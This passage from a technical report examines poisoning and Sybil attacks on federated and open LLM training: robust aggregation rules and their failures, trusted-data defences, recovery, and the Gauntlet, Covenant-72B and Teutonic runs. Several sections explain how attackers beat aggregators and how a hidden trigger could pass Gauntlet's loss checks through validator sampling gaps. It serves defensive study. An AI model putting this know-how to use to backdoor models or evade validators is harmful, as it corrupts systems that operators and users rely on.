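An attacker who knows the server's rule can therefore choose how much to vary the fakes, making them identical to defeat the median or Krum, or strongly varied to defeat FoolsGold. Keeping the rule secret would make this choice harder but would not help much against inverted labels, which defeated the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

### What identity checks add

The researchers' identity check accepts updates only from hospitals with a valid credential. In every Sybil attack they tried, it kept the AUC at about 0.87, close to the score without an attack, and it rejected all 15,785 submissions from fake participants during training. The check ignores the content of updates and the fake participants had no credentials, so these results test the software more than they add to what is known about learning.

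The check gave no protection against a real hospital that inverted its own labels. When the largest hospital did this and the server averaged the updates, the AUC was 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480 in three runs. When the two largest did, it was 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. These two hospitals were only a fifth of the participants, but averaging gave them extra weight because they had the most data.

Taking the median after the identity check solved both problems. The AUC was 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 fakes, and at least 0.893 with one or two malicious insiders. The check kept fakes from forming a majority, and the median limited the influence of the few malicious hospitals that passed it. The median would have had no honest majority to rely on if six of the ten real hospitals had been malicious, or if the issuer had approved enough fake ones, but the researchers tested neither case.

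The experiment shows the pattern of failure more reliably than the exact size of the losses. The ten hospitals were created by splitting one hospital system's records, and the model had only 4,225 parameters, whereas language models have billions. Each result comes from three to five runs. The attacks were simple and untargeted, and better-designed ones can damage a robust rule even when attackers are a minority.

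### Other experiments at and beyond one half

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) made exactly half of the ten participants malicious. The attackers joined in round 15 of 50. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on handwritten digits after that point. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Reversed updates | Random noise |
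|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 98.4 | 41.3 | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 98.4 | 34.7 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| Krum | 97.6 | 48.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

The median and trimmed mean failed against all three attacks. Krum failed only against wrong labels, and on colour photographs it withstood those too. As in the hospital experiment, Krum did well when malicious updates were scattered and badly when they resembled one another.

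*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) increased the malicious share from 10% to 90% in simulations with 100 participants. At 50%, the accuracy of most existing defences dropped abruptly to the level of plain averaging. One of them, FLAME, groups updates and treats the smallest group as malicious, an assumption that fails when attackers are the majority. The defences that kept working either had trusted data or, like the paper's own method, did not assume that the larger group was honest.

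Hidden triggers broke most of the existing defences at a slightly lower share of malicious participants. When that share reached 40% to 50%, the main trigger attacks began to succeed almost every time, while hardly affecting accuracy on ordinary images.

### Would an operator notice?

An operator with reliable test data would easily notice the failures in the tables above, such as a digit classifier falling from 98% to 41% or a medical model ranking patients the wrong way round. Kritharakis and colleagues also used trusted images to defend the model during training. Their server scored each participant's submission on these images and averaged only the better-scoring group. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed above 98% under all three attacks. The trusted images were unusually well suited to this purpose because they came from the same collection as the participants' own data.

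Many operators have no trusted data for testing the model. The AUC figures in the hospital study come from records set aside at the real hospitals, but a server in a real project would not have these, because federated learning is meant to let hospitals keep their records. The operator could ask each participant to test the model and report the result, but the fake participants could report excellent scores and outvote the real hospitals again.

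Test data from the same public as the training data can be just as misleading. Suppose a chatbot's developer sets aside 1,000 user ratings to test a reward model, and 60% of them come from attackers who always disagree with honest users. A model that has learned the attackers' preferences will agree with 600 of the ratings and one that has learned honest users' preferences with only 400, so the developer would choose the poisoned model. To avoid this, the developer needs test ratings from people it has chosen independently, such as paid staff.

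Individual participants may detect an attack before the server does. In the hospital study, models that hospitals trained alone had an average AUC of 0.850 on their own patients. A hospital that tested a shared model and got an AUC of 0.2 would know that something was wrong and could stop using it. A person who rates chatbot answers has no comparable test. They can complain about a bad answer, but the operator may not be able to tell their complaint from a fake one.

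Monitoring a model over time can reveal a sudden attack. In the experiments by Kritharakis and colleagues, accuracy on the digits dropped sharply under the failing rules when the attack began, and did not recover. Small or gradual changes are harder to interpret because honest training also varies. In one of the hospital study's runs, the AUC was only 0.819 with no attack. A drop of 0.05 might therefore be normal variation, but a drop to 0.2 is very unlikely to be.

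Accuracy tests and monitoring are much less useful against targeted poisoning, because a model with a hidden trigger can pass every test that does not contain the trigger.

### Rolling back and retraining

Once an operator notices a failure, the simplest remedy is to return to an earlier version of the model. This could have worked well in the hospital study. In runs without an attack, the model reached its best AUC within the first ten rounds. In the attacked runs, the fakes did not join until round 10. An operator who had saved the model from round 5 would have lost little by going back to it. The operator of a chatbot that has learned from months of feedback would lose much more.

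Rollback also requires knowing when the attack began. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) notes that the server's operator usually doesn't know this, and so may not be able to pick a clean version of the model. If attackers were present from the first round, no clean version exists. The operator can instead remove the attackers and train again from the beginning, but participants then have to repeat all their work.

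FedRecover reduces this cost by reusing old updates:

1. During the original training, the server saves every version of the model and every participant's updates.
2. When it identifies attackers, it removes them and starts a new model.
3. In most rounds, it estimates what each remaining participant would send, using that participant's saved updates.
4. It asks participants for real updates in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate is suspiciously large.

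In one test, 40 malicious participants planted a trigger that worked every time. Recovery reduced its success rate to 1%, the same as full retraining did, but required 88% less work on average from the remaining participants.

Storing the updates for this method can take a lot of space on the server. With 25 participants and 50 rounds, the small hospital model would produce only about 20 megabytes of updates, but a language model with eight billion parameters would produce about 20 terabytes. The method also cannot work in systems that hide individual updates from the server for privacy. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a more efficient method, which saves only the most important history and returns to a version of the model that the attackers had not yet affected much.

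All of these methods depend on identifying the attackers, which is hardest when they are the majority. If the server looks for participants who differ from most others, it will flag the honest ones. With 10 real hospitals and 15 fakes that send similar updates, it could remove all the real hospitals and retrain the model entirely on the fakes' updates.

Cao and colleagues report that FedRecover still works when the server misidentifies some participants, but that is very different from mistaking the attackers as a group for the honest participants, and vice versa. Like FedRecover, the recovery method in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) starts only after the server has detected malicious or inconsistent participants.

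An operator therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on which group is larger, such as trusted test data or information about the accounts. Cao and colleagues mention internet addresses, network behaviour and social connections, which existing methods use to find Sybils. If 15 hospitals share one internet address, the operator can remove them even though they outnumber the others.

### Has this happened to a deployed model?

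There appears to be no public record of a deployed model failing because malicious participants outnumbered honest ones. All the failures described in this section happened in simulations. The real incidents described earlier do not qualify, because Microsoft never said how many people attacked Tay, Digg was not training a model on its votes, and OpenAI did not attribute its faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 to an attack.

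As with phone keyboards, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because even a company that recognised one might have little reason to disclose it.

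## Training without an honest majority

The label-swapping argument shows that a server cannot distinguish honest from malicious groups using only their contributions, but outside information can make this possible. If ten hospitals send one kind of update and 15 fake ones send another, a server with 50 patient records it has checked itself can test which kind gives better predictions on those records. The result does not depend on which group is larger.

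In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) worked out how much a learner can achieve when most of its data is bad. In their setting, a share α of the data comes from the genuine source. The rest may be anything, including examples that an attacker chose after seeing the genuine ones. The learner can either return several answers or use a few trusted examples to choose one of them.

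### A short list of answers

Suppose a server receives ten reports: 10, 11, 50, 51, 200, 201, 500, 501, 1,000 and 1,001. Two of them are genuine, and genuine reports differ by no more than 1, but nothing else is known about them. Any of the five pairs could be genuine, so no rule can reliably pick the right one. A list of all five averages (10.5, 50.5, 200.5, 500.5 and 1,000.5) must include the genuine pair's average, but a list of only four could omit it. In the worst case, the server therefore needs about five candidates when α = 0.2, and about 1/α in general.

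This approach is known as list-decodable learning. Charikar and colleagues call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the right one. Attackers can add only a limited number of false candidates to the list, because each needs the support of about as many data points as there are genuine ones. If 80% of the data is malicious, it can support four false candidates. Malicious data that stays close to the genuine data may not produce a new candidate, but it can shift the right one only slightly.

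The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. It gives every data point its own copy of the model's parameters and fits each copy to its point, while keeping all the copies inside one small region.
2. It removes points that distort the shape of this region too much. Attackers can influence the honest copies only through the region's shape, so this step limits their influence.
3. It sorts the remaining copies into clusters and repeats the procedure within each cluster, which gives one candidate per cluster.

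The main guarantee applies when each data point has a bowl-shaped cost function. The algorithm then returns at most 1/((1 − δ)α) candidates, where the operator can set δ anywhere between 0 and ½. Leaving aside constants, the best candidate's error is at most

s × √(log(2/α) / (αδ)),

where s measures how much the genuine data vary. The table gives the values for δ = ½, with the error as a multiple of s.

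| Genuine share of data | Fewest candidates that can be enough | Most candidates the algorithm returns | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 32.6 |

A smaller δ shortens the list but weakens the guarantee. When 20% of the data is genuine, setting δ to 0.1 limits the list to five candidates and raises the error factor to 10.7. Charikar and colleagues also show that a single candidate is enough to estimate an average when at least 51% of the data is genuine.

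These results do not transfer directly to large models. The loss functions of neural networks are not bowl-shaped, and the researchers acknowledge that their basic bound guarantees almost nothing even for a simple linear classifier. The method also needs at least d/α data points to estimate an average when each point is a list of d numbers and a fraction α of the points are genuine. The hospital model described earlier had 4,225 parameters, so if each participant's update counted as one data point and 20% were genuine, the guarantee would require about 21,000 participants, while the experiment had at most 25.

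### Choosing with a few trusted examples

In the example with ten reports, one trusted report of 201 would be enough to pick 200.5 from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. The learner has a large untrusted dataset, a share α of which is genuine, and a small number of verified examples from the genuine source.

A few verified examples can be enough because they are used only to choose between finished candidates. Fifty patient records are too few to train a medical model with thousands of parameters, but they may be enough to identify which of five trained models is right. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing from 100 candidates takes less than three times as many as choosing from five. In some problems, a single verified example gives a useful guarantee, although it may fail if that example is unusual.

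A method that works with three verified examples can also be used when there are none. The learner picks three examples at random from the untrusted data, treats them as verified, and repeats this with new triples to build a list of candidate answers. If 20% of the data is genuine, about one in 125 triples contains only genuine examples (0.2³ = 0.008), so a few hundred tries would probably produce a list that includes a good answer.

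Trusted examples cannot rescue a list whose best candidate is poor, and the errors in the table remain even with unlimited data. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can remove this limit. They considered genuine data that follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction. To find the average to within ε standard deviations, the list needs about

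exp(c × log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, where c is a constant. They also proved that no method can manage with a list of a substantially smaller order. Earlier efficient methods could not bring the error below roughly √log(1/α), however much data they had.

Halving the error multiplies the exponent in the number of candidates by four. If 13 candidates were enough for an error of one standard deviation, an error of half a standard deviation would take 13⁴, or about 29,000. The number of trusted examples grows only by a factor of 16 and does not depend on the number of parameters.

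For now this is a theoretical advance, because the amount of untrusted data the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. No dataset would be large enough for a list of 29,000. Chen, Compton and colleagues call the algorithm efficient because, for fixed α and ε, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of parameters.

### FLTrust and Zeno

Practical methods for federated learning use trusted data in every round, instead of waiting to choose between finished models. In *FLTrust*, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, the server computes an update of its own, g₀, from a small set of clean examples. It then handles each participant's update in four steps:

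1. It measures the cosine similarity between the participant's update and g₀, which is positive if they point in broadly the same direction.
2. It uses this similarity as the participant's trust score, or 0 if the similarity is negative.
3. It rescales the participant's update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose g₀ is (3, 4). An honest participant who sends (4, 3) gets a trust score of 0.96, and an attacker who sends (−30, −40) gets 0. Four cleverer attackers each send (50, 0). Each gets a trust score of 0.6, and the server shortens their updates to (5, 0). The weighted average is about (4.7, 0.9). The attackers have pulled it well away from (3, 4), but a small enough step in this direction still reduces the error on the trusted examples. Every update with nonzero weight has a positive similarity to g₀, so their average does too,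 whatever share of participants is malicious.

Cao, Fang and colleagues tested FLTrust against attacks designed to defeat it, with 40% to 60% of participants malicious. Using fewer than 100 trusted examples, FLTrust still trained models about as accurate as those trained by plain averaging with no attack.

The trusted examples must resemble the participants' data. If the server's patient records all come from adults, the update from a children's hospital may point away from g₀ and get no weight, while an attacker who imitates adult data gets a large weight. The method then excludes honest participants with unusual data, as a median does, but it compares them with the server's records rather than with the other participants.

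Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta introduced in 2019, tests what each update does to the model. The server computes the loss, a measure of the model's error, on a few trusted examples before and after it applies the update. If x is the current model and u the update, the score is

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where f is the loss on the trusted examples, γ is the step size and ρ sets a penalty for large updates. The server averages the updates with the highest scores and drops the rest.

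Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 and seven participants each send an update. The two honest updates would reduce the loss to 1.90 and 1.92, and each of the five malicious updates would raise it to 2.40. If the penalties are small, a server that keeps the best two updates drops all the malicious ones. If it kept three, it would include one malicious update. Zeno can therefore work with a single honest participant, but the operator still needs an upper limit on the number of attackers. In the experiments, Zeno outperformed the median and Krum when 12 of 20 participants were faulty.

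Zeno uses new trusted examples in each round, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare an update that does well on them and badly elsewhere. But the server has to run the model on these examples once for every participant, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Both Zeno and FLTrust depend on an honest server, because whoever runs it can choose the trusted examples or misreport the scores.

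### MUDGUARD and separate models

MUDGUARD needs no trusted data, and Wang and colleagues tested it with up to 90% of participants malicious. It compares every pair of updates, groups similar ones, and averages the updates within each group. It then sends each group's model only to that group's members. If 90 attackers and 10 honest hospitals form separate groups, the attackers' updates damage only the attackers' model.

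In effect, MUDGUARD returns a list of models without needing to identify the good one. On average, its models were about 0.8 percentage points less accurate than those from plain averaging without an attack, and attacks succeeded at most about 5% of the time. MUDGUARD also divides the work between several servers and uses cryptography to protect against dishonest ones, so it relies less on the server than Zeno and FLTrust do.

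The method works only if honest and malicious updates differ enough to separate. Attackers whose updates closely resemble honest ones may end up in the honest group, where they can do less damage per round but may outnumber the honest participants. Honest participants who differ from one another may be split into several small groups, each with too little data to train a good model.

Sending each group its own model works for hospitals because every hospital that uses a model also helped to train it. A public chatbot also serves millions of people who never gave feedback and so belong to no group. Its developer would still have to choose one of the models for them, and that choice again requires outside information.

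### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Open training of language models has used some of these ideas. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system behind the 72-billion-parameter run with open membership. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own coin, TAO. The validator's scores determine both who gets paid and whose updates go into the model.

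The main score is almost the same as Zeno's. The validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of text before and after it applies a participant's update:

L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the update, D is the sample and β is a small step. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.490 after it, the participant scores 0.010. An update that raises the loss to 2.503 scores −0.003.

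These scores vary a lot from round to round, even when a participant does nothing differently. The validator therefore ranks participants within each round and uses the rankings to update each participant's long-term rating, similar to the player ratings in competitive games.

A participant could score well by copying someone else's update, or by registering several times and sending the same update from each account. To prevent this, the validator assigns each participant some text to train on and checks whether the update improves the model more on that text than on random text. If it does, the participant gets +1 for the round, and otherwise −1. A participant who trained on the assigned text might get +1 in 90% of rounds, for an average of 0.8. A copier would get +1 about half the time, for an average of 0. Gauntlet multiplies this average by the long-term rating, so the copier earns almost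 nothing.

This check makes each account do its own work but does not establish who owns the account. The payment formula also discourages people from splitting their computing power between accounts, because payment rises with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest score. One participant with a lead of 10 earns ten times as much as ten participants with a lead of 1 each combined.

The validator also runs checks that need less computation, on more participants. It penalises participants whose updates arrive late or have the wrong format, or whose copy of the model is more than about three steps out of date. Each failure cuts the participant's average by a quarter, so four in a row reduce it by more than two-thirds. Lidin and colleagues also rescaled every update to the same length in their first open run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They averaged the 15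 best-rated participants' updates with equal weight and ignored the rest.

### Where attackers could get through

The loss score tests each update on text rather than comparing it with other updates, so an honest participant could score well even if everyone else were malicious. But the published rule fills 15 places by rank. If ten honest participants and 15 attackers took part, at least five places would go to attackers unless the validator left them empty. The validator seems to have left places empty in the 72-billion-parameter run, where participants usually submitted more than 20 updates per round and it could use up to 20, but it used about 17 on average.

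Attackers could also exploit the gaps between tests. In the smaller run, validators could measure the loss for only five participants per round. If they chose at random from 25 participants, each would have a one-in-five chance of being tested in any round. A participant with a good rating could then send five harmful updates in a row and have a 33% chance of never being tested. The checks that need less computation would not stop this, because they do not measure whether an update is harmful.

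Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape detection, and that one bad update may count before the participant's rating falls. They say that equal scaling greatly reduced the impact of faulty or malicious participants in practice. Their reported simulations included a participant that trained on twice the usual amount of text and another that fell three rounds behind, but no poisoning. The ratings correctly rewarded the first and penalised the second.

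### Covenant-72B

The 72-billion-parameter model is called Covenant-72B. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, an account by the model's builders, says that training began on 12 September with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The finished model was trained on about 1.1 trillion.

Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Meta's model scored 84.3%. Meta had trained its model on nearly twice as much text, but released it in 2023. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449*, an AI newsletter, that Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

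The builders ran these tests themselves, although they used public benchmarks and released the model, so others can repeat the tests. The scores are good evidence that open training can work at this scale, and a crude attack that ruined most updates would have lowered them. But nobody knows how many participants were malicious, if any, so the scores do not show that Gauntlet can withstand a malicious majority.

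They are even weaker evidence about targeted poisoning, because a model with a hidden trigger can do as well on standard tests as a clean one. Gauntlet's loss score has the same weakness. Suppose an attacker trains properly on the assigned text and adds a few documents that teach the model to respond to a rare phrase. The update scores well because it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, and the validator's random sample almost certainly does not contain the phrase.

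In each round of the Covenant-72B run, a participant trained on about 5,760 passages. A round took about 21 minutes, so an attacker who replaced one passage per round with a poisoned one would have used 250 poisoned passages in less than four days. In the experiments described earlier, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in much smaller models.

Several features of the run would have made this harder. The server averaged the attacker's update with those of about 16 others. Participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in an update and held the rest back for later rounds, so a faint signal might have taken longer to get through. The attacker would have needed eight expensive chips. The main text of the Covenant-72B report describes no test of such an attack, so the attack's chance of success is unknown.

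### Who controls the validator

Gauntlet relies on an honest validator instead of an honest majority of participants. In the version Lidin and colleagues describe, several validators can post scores, but the one with the most coins at stake chooses whose updates to use and supplies the current model to participants who join late. If that validator were dishonest, it could select only updates from its own accounts, and honest participants could not outvote it. Dividing this power between several validators would help, but the model's safety would then depend on how much of the stake honest validators held.

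A dispute soon after the run showed how much control over the underlying network matters. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of a network he presented as decentralised. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's projects and shut down some of their infrastructure. Steeves did not directly address the claims but said the episode would lead to projects that run without a leader.

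Dare's allegations are one side of a commercial dispute. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the departing team sold $10 million worth of TAO. But if the allegations are accurate, one person could cut off the payments that attract honest participants, and a scoring rule for updates doesn't protect against that.

Covenant AI said it would continue elsewhere and announce new projects, but no later training run by the company appears to be public. *OAPN #3*, a post by the competing network OpenAgents, claims that some people connected with the project have moved there.

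Others took over Covenant's part of the network, renamed it Teutonic and, according to BlockEden.xyz, planned a trillion-parameter model. The model they released after a competition from June to August 2026 was much smaller. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the model has 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced these results.

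Teutonic chose between whole models instead of averaging participants' updates. Each participant took the current best model, trained it on any data they liked and submitted the result as a challenger. An evaluator compared the two models' losses on the same passages. The challenger replaced the current model if its loss was lower by a set margin and the difference was too large to be luck. This happened in 203 of 2,163 contests.

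With this design, the share of honest participants hardly matters for general quality, because bad challengers lose however many there are. But a winner supplies the entire model, whereas a participant in Covenant-72B supplied about one-seventeenth of an update. A single attacker who made a real improvement could plant a trigger in the same submission, and later participants would build on the poisoned model. Their training might remove the trigger, but the evaluator has no test for it. Dendrite Holdings also does not identify the 12 datasets used for evaluation, so outsiders cannot check what the winning models were tested on.

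### Trusted data for contested preferences

Trusted data is cheap for next-word prediction because the text itself supplies the correct answers. If a passage reads "the cat sat on the mat", two honest validators would agree that the word after "the cat sat on the" is "mat". A validator that sets aside one 2,048-token passage can test a model on about 2,000 predictions without paying anyone to label them. It still has to choose passages that represent ordinary writing and that nobody has tampered with.

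With preference feedback, someone has to judge which answers are better, but this may not take many ratings. Suppose a developer has two reward models, the first trained mainly by honest users and the second by attackers, and pays trusted raters to judge only the answers on which the models disagree. If the raters agree with the first model 60% of the time, 200 ratings will identify it more than 99% of the time. At $1 per rating, that costs $200.

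Deciding whom to trust is much harder. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the verified examples come from the same source as the genuine data. For medical records, that source is real patients of the kind the model will serve. Honest people have different preferences, so preference data may have no single source.

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 honest users wanted short answers and 40 wanted detailed ones. If the developer's staff prefer detail, or follow guidelines that favour it, they will choose the model that the minority trained through their ratings, and the method will treat the other 60 honest users as attackers. A median would have ignored the 40 who wanted detail, so neither approach is neutral.

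The same problem affects lists of candidates. Charikar and colleagues note that their mathematics also applies to data from several genuine sources, since a learner can treat any one of them as real and the rest as fake. A list of five reward models might therefore represent five honest communities, or four honest communities and one group of attackers. Trusted raters can choose the model they prefer, but their choice does not show that the people behind the other four were malicious.

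A developer could reduce its own influence by inviting a random sample of users to serve as trusted raters, after checking that each is a real person. These raters would represent the public better than staff would, though the people who accept may differ from those who refuse. Attackers who control many accounts would also receive many invitations, so the identity check has to work. With only a few hundred raters, the developer could afford to check each one carefully.

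Even a good panel provides little information about unusual subjects. If one user in 1,000 cares about a subject, a panel of 1,000 will include about one such person. Attackers can concentrate on these subjects, where trusted ratings and honest feedback are both scarce.

Some judgements about answers are less contested, such as whether code works, whether it has security flaws, and whether a medical claim fits the evidence. Developers can run the code and pay specialists to check the rest. These checks cost more than collecting clicks from users, and specialists sometimes disagree, but they provide trusted data that does not depend on what most users prefer. Developers have no such check for whether an answer about abortion is fair or a joke is funny.
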